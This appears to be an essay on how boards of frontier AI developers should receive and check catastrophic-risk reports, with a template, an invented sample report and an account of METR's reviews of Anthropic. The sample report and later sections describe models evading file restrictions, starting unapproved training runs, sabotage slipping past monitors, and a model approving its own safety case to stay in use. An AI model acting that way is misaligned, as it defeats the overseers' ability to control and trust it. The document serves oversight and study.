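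Board papers at financial firms often exceed a thousand pages, according to *Information overload*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW. Risk reporting is part of the reason. When ICAEW asked why papers were growing, it found that 88% contained more reporting on risk. If a developer adds a catastrophic risk report to papers that long, the board may pay less attention to the subject.

### Seven fields on one page

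A workable report has a cover page and one page for each threat pathway, with the same seven fields in the same order in every report. The CRO's staff write the report, but the chair of the risk committee controls the template, so managers cannot drop a field when its contents become embarrassing. Each entry cites the test record or memo behind it, which any director may open.

The first field shows evidence of what the model can do, alongside the threshold and the previous model's result. Directors can then see how much margin remains and how fast it is shrinking. Staff can make a model look less capable by testing it with too little time, weak tools or poor instructions. Anthropic's original policy suggested devoting 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of real attackers.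 The newer rule is closer to the real threat but easier to interpret loosely, so the field should state the hours, the tools and the version of the model tested.

The report should next cover the company's safeguards and the tests staff ran on them. Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, suggests a question to ask about safeguards in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, published by Columbia Law School: "what evidence shows they work?" The long lists of protections that managers like to present look reassuring but don't provide that evidence, so the entry should give test results, such as how many attackers tried to get through and how many succeeded. These results can still overstate how well the safeguards work if the company hires weak attackers or tunes its filters to attacks it knows are coming. Directors should therefore know who the attackers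 were and whether they had beaten any other company's safeguards.

Incidents and near misses are the only evidence that comes from real use, and unlike catastrophes, they happen often enough to show a trend. But a count of zero may mean that nobody looked, and a manager can lower the count by narrowing the definition of an incident. Aviation has had some success in getting people to report. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A board can likewise avoid discouraging reports by never linking bonuses to a low count. It should also ask how long each event lasted before anyone noticed it.

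The fourth field gives a range for the yearly risk and the basis for it. A range shows disagreement among specialists that an average would hide. Staff can make it useless by widening it to cover every possibility, or misleading by dropping the highest estimate as an outlier. The entry should include how many people gave estimates, what evidence they had seen, and why the highest and lowest differ. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists have no consensus from those where the right practice is known but companies have not followed it. This distinction helps directors because they can fund tests that haven't been done, but can only allow a wider safety margin where the science is unsettled.

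Directors also need to see the strongest internal dissent. At Credit Suisse, one case went no higher because the committee agreed. Managers could pick a weak objection that is easy to rebut, so the person who disagrees should write the entry, in at most 100 words, and managers should reply separately without editing it. If nobody disagrees, the CRO lists the people asked. The committee should be worried if the page shows no dissent for a whole year.

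The sixth field records changes to the method, which directors at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank needed to know about. Staff can avoid reporting a change by calling it a "refinement", or can make five small changes and report none of them. They should have to report any change that could affect a result, and show the old and new results side by side.

The last field is the decision that staff want from the board. Board Intelligence and NACD advise managers to include a direct request in every paper, even one sent only for information. Directors can easily note a report and forget it if it contains no request. But whoever frames the choice can strongly influence the answer, for example by pairing a sensible plan with an absurd one or by asking the day before launch. So the entry should include at least one option more cautious than the one managers prefer, what the company would give up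 by choosing it, and the last date on which the board can do so.

The cover page lists the pathways, starting with the worst. It also names any pathway that staff considered but left out and gives the reason, because the simplest way to game all seven fields at once is to omit a pathway's page.

### When a number belongs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under its rewritten policy, rated four kinds of risk in words. It gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to both the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and the risk that the models would help small groups make known types of biological or chemical weapon. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can roughly rank the risks from these ratings, but not assign odds to them.

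The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed scale of probability phrases, in which "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports expressed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought the answers closer to the official meaning and to one another. A follow-up in 24 countries, published in 2014, produced similar results.

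The volunteers were members of the public and the probabilities were much larger than those a developer would report, so directors may read small risks differently. But the experiments suggest that words can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. A director might take "very low" to mean 5% a year, an intolerable risk, and then see colleagues approve it.

Rounding probabilities to words also loses information. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues rounded more than 800,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. Those questions had answers within months, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe may never be scored in the same way.

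People tend to find a risk of "1 in 200" more alarming than "5 in 1,000", though the two are equal. Staff could exploit this by switching formats, so the template should require a single format. Percent per year is a reasonable choice.

The report should include a probability only when it refers to a defined event over a defined period, when a reader can trace it to tests or to particular people's estimates, and when a different value would lead to a different decision. Otherwise staff should report what they can count, such as how many planted acts of sabotage the monitors missed, and say that they cannot convert it into a probability. Omitting the probability is better than inventing one, because directors will compare the invented figure with their limit.

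### A worked report

The tables below show four pages of an invented report for the fictional developer. Its board still accepts a total risk of at most 0.25% a year, but has now divided that into 0.1% for biological and chemical misuse, 0.1% for misaligned model actions (actions, including sabotage, that pursue aims the developer did not intend), 0.03% for cyber misuse and 0.02% for pathways nobody has identified. Automated AI research has no share because it causes harm by speeding up the other pathways.

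| | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Amber | Green |
| Capability against its threshold | Six specialists' median estimate of a group's chance of success with the model's help is 0.08% (previous model: 0.04%). Amber begins above 0.05% and red above 0.1%. | Working alone, the model broke into 3 of 20 well-defended test systems (previous model: 1). Red begins at 5. |
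| Safeguards and their tests | Sixty outside teams each spent two weeks trying to get past the filters. None succeeded. | Monitors blocked 188 of 200 disguised requests for help with an attack. They must block at least 180. |
| Incidents and near misses | A software update switched off one filter for nine hours. Staff checked the traffic and found no dangerous answers. | A thief with a customer's password sent 1,100 attack requests over two days before staff closed the account. |
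| Range and its basis | 0.02% to 0.3% a year, from the specialists' estimates and the team test. Limit: 0.1%. | 0.002% to 0.02% a year, from four specialists' estimates. Limit: 0.03%. |
| Strongest dissent | The specialist with the highest estimate thinks the tests leave out practical laboratory advice, where the model helps most. | An engineer thinks the monitors miss attacks that users split among several accounts. |
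| Change in method | None | To save money, testers gave the model 20 hours per system instead of 40. |
| Decision for the board | Release now, or first hire 119 more teams | None |

| | Misaligned model actions | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Red | Amber |
| Capability against its threshold | The model can work alone on research for about 30 hours (previous model: 12). The company passed its eight-hour threshold last year. | Research is moving 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI (last quarter: 1.3). Amber begins at 1.5 and red at 2. |
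| Safeguards and their tests | Monitors missed 7 of 100 planted acts of sabotage (last month: 4). Red begins at 6. | A person approves every training run. In a sample of 50 approvals, nine took less than five minutes. |
| Incidents and near misses | A model that could not open a restricted file copied it with another tool. Staff noticed after 19 hours. | A model started a small training run without approval. A spending cap stopped it within an hour. |
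| Range and its basis | No usable range. Five specialists' estimates run from 0.001% to 1% a year. Limit: 0.1%. | No probability. Staff expect the pace to reach red in 4 to 14 months. |
| Strongest dissent | The head of monitoring thinks real sabotage would be harder to spot than anything staff plant. | A manager thinks the pace has already doubled, because the estimate leaves out a model that only her team uses. |
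| Change in method | The newest model now writes the planted acts. The same monitors missed 4 of 100 in the older set, which people wrote. | Staff no longer count gains from extra computing power. The old method gives 1.8. |
| Decision for the board | Keep models from writing training code until staff have tested 500 acts from each set, or grant a waiver | Measure the pace monthly instead of quarterly |

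### What a director would ask

A director reading the biological page might ask how the range relates to the limit. After sixty failed attempts, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4.9% of teams can get past the filters. It assumes that 20 groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, so the highest specialist estimate, 0.3%, gives a yearly risk of 20 × 4.9% × 0.3%, or about 0.3%. That is three times the limit, but the median estimate, 0.08%, gives a risk below it.

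The two options on the page come from this gap. If the dissenting specialist is right, the company can stay within its limit only if no more than 1.7% of groups get past the filters. Showing that would take 179 teams, and all of them would have to fail. The company has used 60, so it needs 119 more. Directors can compare the cost of the extra teams with the harm that could follow from being wrong, without deciding whether the specialist is right.

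The cyber page is green and contains no request to the board, so a hurried director would skip it. But the testers cut the time allowed for each system from 40 hours to 20, and the new model still broke into three systems, compared with one for the previous model. Nobody knows how many it would break into with the full 40 hours, and the risk statement requires staff to run the old test alongside any replacement. The test is also small, with only 20 systems. A model able to break into a quarter of such systems, which is the red threshold, would break into three or fewer of the 20 about 23% of the time. The director should ask for a rerun with the original 40 hours before the release.

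The page for misaligned actions may lead directors to ask whether the monitors have become worse. They probably haven't, since they missed four of the older planted acts both last month and this month. They missed more of the acts that the newest model wrote, which may be harder to spot, or the difference may be luck. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap of three or more misses would still occur more than 40% of the time, so the proposal is to test 500 acts from each set. Until then, the company's protocol uses the worse result, and the models are kept away from training code.

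On the last page, staff mistakenly compared this quarter's 1.6 with last quarter's 1.3, which came from the old method. The old method now gives 1.8, so the pace rose by 0.5 in three months, not 0.3. At that rate it would reach 2 in about five weeks, but the staff forecast puts this at four months at the earliest. Under the protocol, any forecast of red within 90 days goes to the CRO and the committee's chair, but they did not receive this required warning because staff changed the method.

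### What one score would have hidden

Suppose managers had sent the board only one figure. They would have added the specialists' median estimates for each pathway, 0.08% for biological and chemical misuse, 0.01% for cyber misuse and 0.02% for misaligned actions, to get 0.11% a year. That is less than half the annual risk the board accepts, so the report would have recommended releasing the model.

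Every number in that calculation is defensible, but the total leaves out almost everything the directors needed. It excludes automated research and does not show that the monitors failed their test or that the testers halved the hours. The highest estimates add up to 1.32%, more than five times the ceiling, and about three-quarters of that comes from one person's estimate of the risk from misaligned actions. That person may be wrong, but the board should hear their reasoning.

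Averaging the colors would be no better. One green, two ambers and a red average to amber. Work continues at amber under the company's protocol, so the models would have kept writing training code.

The template should forbid staff from averaging pathways or using room under one limit to make up for a breach of another. Banks can sometimes offset one risk with another, but a lower chance of a cyberattack does nothing to prevent an epidemic, and faster AI research can raise every other risk at once. Staff may add up the high ends of the ranges to see whether the total could exceed the board's ceiling, but they should show the parts beside the sum and name any pathway that has no number.

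### How Anthropic's public reports compare

Anthropic's policy, which lists what its public Risk Reports must contain, is the most detailed published model for a board to start from. The table compares those required contents with the seven fields.

| Field | What Anthropic's policy requires |
|---|---|
| Capability against its threshold | Test results for each model covered, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold |
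| Safeguards and their tests | The protections in place, with a discussion of how effective they are |
| Incidents and near misses | No separate entry, though the report must cover notable departures from the protections described earlier |
| Range and its basis | An analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards; no number required |
| Strongest dissent | Not in the public report; the board receives the internal feedback alongside it |
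| Change in method | Changes to protections and to the company's safety goals; no entry for changes to tests |
| Decision | Why the company believes the benefits justify the risks |

The February report follows this scheme closely and in some places goes into more detail than one page could. It examines eight routes by which a model might commit or assist sabotage, from planting hidden flaws in code to poisoning the data used to train its successors. It is also more than 100 pages long. At their reported reading speed, directors would need nearly two hours to read it, about half the time they usually spend preparing for a whole meeting. The length is justified in a public report, which has to let outside researchers check the company's reasoning. But directors need a shorter document that leads to a decision, with the full report as supporting material.

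Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also cover different risks. Anthropic's four thresholds include two for biological and chemical weapons and none for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A board report that used only Anthropic's headings would have no page on cyberattacks.

The policy has one requirement that the seven fields lack. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given anything learned since. On the report's cover page, a board could review each of its decisions from the previous year in the same way. Directors would see how often they had been too optimistic, and staff would know that somebody would check their forecasts.

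Anthropic's report also weighs benefits and concludes that the company's work so far has been worth the risk to society, partly because staying in business lets it do useful things such as safety research. Directors should hear that argument, but only in the paper that proposes a release. If benefits appear on the pathway pages, the staff who estimate the danger will know what their estimate has to justify.

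### Expertise, overload and lawsuits

The CLS Blue Sky Blog article cites surveys in which two-thirds of directors said their boards knew too little about AI, and only 23% called themselves fluent in it. The surveys covered directors of all kinds of companies. Directors of frontier AI developers probably know more, though Anthropic's trustees come mostly from outside the field.

In the worked example, a director who doesn't know how a model works could find the halved test time, the mixed-up methods and the gap between the highest estimate and the limit by doing arithmetic and comparing entries. But no one could tell from the page alone whether the 20 test systems resembled real hospitals or power companies, so the committee's own specialist has to check that.

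The same article warns about boards that receive "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter", and a one-page report could become just that. The fields for dissent and changes in method are the main protection, because they contain what a manager would cut first. The article also recommends treating AI risk as a portfolio, much as a bank prices its loans and holds reserves against losses. That may suit a retailer deciding where to use AI, but it does not suit a developer whose worst loss would fall on the public.

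The overload objection is stronger, since boards already receive more than they can read. If directors spend ten minutes on each of the four pathway pages, the cover and a page on past decisions, they will use an hour, a quarter of the four hours they usually have. The chair should therefore remove about a quarter of the other papers, or the new pages will get 65 seconds each like the rest. The seven fields also become easier to read once directors know their order, because they can go straight to the change in method and then to the dissent.

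A developer with ten pathways would need ten pages, and the board could not discuss them all. The committee might examine three in depth at each meeting, including one that its chair picks at random from those marked green. Staff would then have a reason to keep the green pages accurate.

The third problem, which lawyers will raise, is that a written statement that a model might kill thousands of people would be damaging evidence after a disaster. There is some support for this worry. In an experiment the economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000, nearly 500 people eligible for jury duty considered cases against companies that had analyzed a danger before accepting it. The analysis did not protect the companies, and those that had put a higher value on a human life could face larger awards. Shareholders with a proper purpose can also inspect a Delaware corporation's board minutes and many of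 the papers behind its decisions.

Leaving catastrophic risk out of the board's records also creates legal risk. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the shareholders' claims survived largely because the boards' records did not show directors discussing safety. If a company has no minutes, a Delaware court can order it to produce other records that serve the same purpose, such as emails, which are usually written less carefully than board papers. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company faces more legal risk when its executives tell the public that a risk is low while its engineers write to one another that it is not, than when its board papers and public reports agree.

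Some precautions are reasonable in case the report is used in court. Staff can keep to facts, estimates and reasons, and leave out jokes and speculation about blame. Lawyers can put their advice in a separate memo, which the company can usually keep confidential, although the facts themselves are not protected. Lawyers may correct a factual error in a dissent but should not soften the dissent. Each page should also record what the board decided and why, because a warning with no recorded response would be especially damaging in court.

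## Checking that the report is true

A board risk report can be complete and still be wrong, even if nobody has lied. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use. It also raised its February rating, "very low but not negligible", of the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A director could not have found the mistake by reading the February rating more carefully.

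The people who write the report also choose the tests, and many of them work for someone who wants the model released. Banks have the same problem. They have other staff validate their models, they employ internal auditors who answer to the board, and they must open their records to government supervisors.

### How banks check their managers' figures

In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks that models should be validated by people who neither built nor use them. Validators check whether the theory behind a model makes sense and whether the model still works as conditions change, and they compare its forecasts with what happened. That comparison is a fairly weak test, even with daily data. Losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk estimate on two or three days in a 250-day year, and the Basel Committee's 1996 rules let a model pass without question if losses exceeded the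 estimate on four days or fewer. If losses exceeded the estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model would still pass about 44% of the time.

An AI developer has no catastrophes to compare with its forecasts, so its validators would have to check the parts of the estimate. They could rerun some of the capability tests, try to get the model to perform better than it did for the first testers, and ask each specialist how the results led to their estimate. They should not accept promises in place of fixes. JPMorgan's validators approved the faulty VaR model because the office promised to automate the copying between spreadsheets, but it never did.

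The OCC's standards protect the head of audit's job, like the CRO's, so internal auditors can criticize both the CRO and the business. If an AI developer's auditors pick 20 of 300 test records at random and compare them with the raw logs, and 30 of the 300 are wrong, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong record. But they would miss a test that nobody ran, or one that staff ran correctly but that measured the wrong thing. Audits can also come too late. JPMorgan's auditors reported on March 30, 2012 that controls in the London operation needed improvement, but the portfolio had already tripled.

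Supervisors can see confidential data, compare one bank with another and order changes, but they still depend on what the bank sends them. In early 2012, JPMorgan left the chief investment office's results out of its standard reports to the OCC, and examiners did not follow up, according to Senate investigators. Supervisors can also see a problem and act too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

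No American agency has powers like these over a frontier AI developer. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself under the AI Act, while American and British government institutes test models mainly by agreement with developers. Most published outside checks come from nonprofits, especially METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of this kind, covered a trial report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let it interview staff. METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also includes a review by two Anthropic employees who had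 not written the report.

Later reviews found mistakes. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR published its original review, an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and a list of the differences. A board should ask its own reviewers to do the same, because a director who sees only the final version cannot tell what the reviewer conceded or what managers fixed.

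The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment. In the August report, Anthropic made its case through a chain of claims. The first was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others were that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July. But this was their best guess, and it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, much less on safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

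The reason for a risk rating matters more to a director than the rating itself, because a reason based on models' limited ability stops holding as the models improve. Suppose a developer expects its models to become able to hide sabotage in 12 months. If progress doubles in speed, the company has six months to find another reason to believe they are safe. The board should therefore ask staff by what date they expect the argument to fail and what evidence will replace it.

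Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for the redactions, they had made the safeguards look better. Readers tend to assume that redactions hide trade secrets and are otherwise neutral, so a reviewer should always say whether the withheld evidence makes the safeguards look stronger or weaker.

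Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence they were given, but they had no way to find a problem that Anthropic's staff had left out or never noticed, such as another gap in the filters. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR said it changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

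### The November assessment

METR had much more access for its next project, an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use.

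According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised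 by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

A manager could have given the board a much more dramatic number. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Doing each task faster does not speed up the company's progress by the same factor, because staff may still have to wait for a training run or discard most of what they try.

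METR also compared the public version of the August report with the private one. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

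Both sentences can be true, and Anthropic did tell the public that it was "less confident" that it had not reached the doubling threshold, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. But a reader of the public sentence would think the company was clearly under the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Directors should read the public and private versions side by side and ask why any claim is stated more confidently in one than in the other.

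The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

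Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so they should get the unredacted review straight from the reviewer, before managers have summarized it.

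### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a safety researcher with only the public version could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

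The first condition has become hard to apply. Anthropic can find, as it did in November, that the company has met the threshold while its newest model has not. The compulsory review depends on what a particular model can do, so the company could argue that the rule does not yet apply. A board can settle this in one sentence by resolving that the condition is met whenever the company is found to have met the threshold.

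Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the people who do the work, and anyone above them in the organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't live with Anthropic's staff or have family or romantic ties to them, though friendships are allowed.

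The reviewers see far more than the public does. Anthropic may withhold information from them only if the law requires it or to protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including their views on whether the redactions are justified. Each section of the report must go to at least one reviewer, so Anthropic can give different sections to different specialists. That makes sense for biology and computer security, but somebody still has to judge the overall risk.

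The timing is the weakest part of the review. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The review could arrive 37 days after the directors get the report, by which time the executives have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and may later require it. Until then, the directors can delay their discussion of any report that supports a major release, or approve the release on condition that the review finds no serious error.

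The policy also requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review resembles a bank's internal audit and explicitly does not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Other developers have also let outsiders assess them, though mostly in trials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with those companies taking part. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In June METR (2026) told its supporters that repeating such a company-wide assessment looked much more promising than examining one model at its release. Company-wide assessments also suit boards better, because a model can spend months working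 on its successor before being released to the public.

OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spend three weeks in the summer looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and wrote a 61-page internal report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness they found that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was also already expanding the system they described, so a director there would need a second test to know how well it works now.

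In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

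Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also argues that METR lacks the independence required of an accountant auditing a company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

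Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails on authority, because a bank can't send its examiners home and they can order it to change. The staffing complaint also has some force, because two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about half a year of one person's work, and the company spends billions of dollars a quarter. But reviewers with no power can still help people who have it. METR's comparison of the two August texts gave the public information that Anthropic had left out. A board can use METR's findings to delay a release, which METR has no legal authority to do.

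METR, which lists Amazon and Google DeepMind among the companies it has worked with, avoids one conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money, though it accepts their tokens. A reviewer can take money from the company under review and still be independent. Banks pay fees to the OCC, but a bank cannot cut its fee because it dislikes a finding. It can sometimes change regulators, however. Countrywide, the mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to a different federal regulator in 2007, a year before it had to sell itself.

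AI developers have even more freedom to choose their reviewers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a large business partnership with the company. The board's risk committee, rather than managers, should therefore set a multi-year budget for each reviewer and approve any decision to replace a reviewer.

### When the AI produces the evidence

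AI models now do much of the checking because humans can't read millions of records. In July, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. It found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff realized that the search had missed a set in which models also had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

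Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but does not prove much, since a process that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if staff designed the search with those four in mind.

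Reading transcripts at random can't rule out a large number of missed incidents. If staff read a random 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% were bad. That could still be more than 470,000 transcripts. A better check is to plant invented incidents of different kinds and count how many the search finds, as the sample protocol does with sabotage. The search may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

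Reviews are less reliable when a model checks its own work or that of a closely related model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they are versions of the same model, they may miss nearly the same ones, and the second reviewer adds little. A misaligned model might also let a bad transcript through on purpose. Using another developer's model as the second reviewer would help with both problems, though models trained on similar data can still miss the same things.

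The August report contains about two pages in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of its misalignment risk. This is useful because a model may notice a gap in an argument that the human writers missed. But a model that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to approve the assessment, so directors should treat its approval as weak evidence. They should give more weight to specific objections, which a person can check whatever the model's motives.

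Anthropic accepts much of this in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that once AI can greatly accelerate research, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Outside reviewers need to consider this too. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis, so it presumably relied on Anthropic's models to help analyze data about those same models. The risk is probably small while models have limited ability to deceive, but METR's October conclusion also rested mainly on the assumption that this ability is limited.

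A board can ask staff to mark which results in its report an AI system produced or graded, and to name the system. A person should be able to use the original logs to reproduce any result that could change a decision. Staff should store those logs where no model can edit them.

### A checklist for directors

The table shows how a director might question an outside review, with METR's November assessment as the example.

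| Question | What a director should want | The November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Named people who have run such tests before and own no shares in the company, and a list of the AI systems they used | A METR team equal to two and a half full-time people. Some METR staff have friends at AI companies. |
| With what access? | The original records, the staff who made them, and the models | Internal scores and data, and about 15 interviews. The team did not use unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse requests. |
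| Who paid? | Someone who cannot cut the budget over a bad result | METR took no fee but accepted free tokens. |
| What was withheld, and from whom? | Nothing from the directors, and a statement of whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower | Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public. |
| What did the reviewer dispute? | A written list, with managers' replies | METR thought the August report understated the speedup, and that the July models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. |

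The chair of the risk committee should ask the reviewer these questions by telephone, without managers on the line, and then ask the CRO the same ones. The calls can reveal disagreements that would not appear in either document, such as the CRO saying the reviewer saw everything when the reviewer says the company refused four requests.

If the last row lists no disputes, the committee should also call the reviewer. METR disputed parts of reports even when it accepted their overall conclusions, so a reviewer with no objections may have had too little time or access. Each dispute should stay on the board risk report until managers fix the problem or persuade the committee that there isn't one. Someone outside the team that made a fix should rerun the test.
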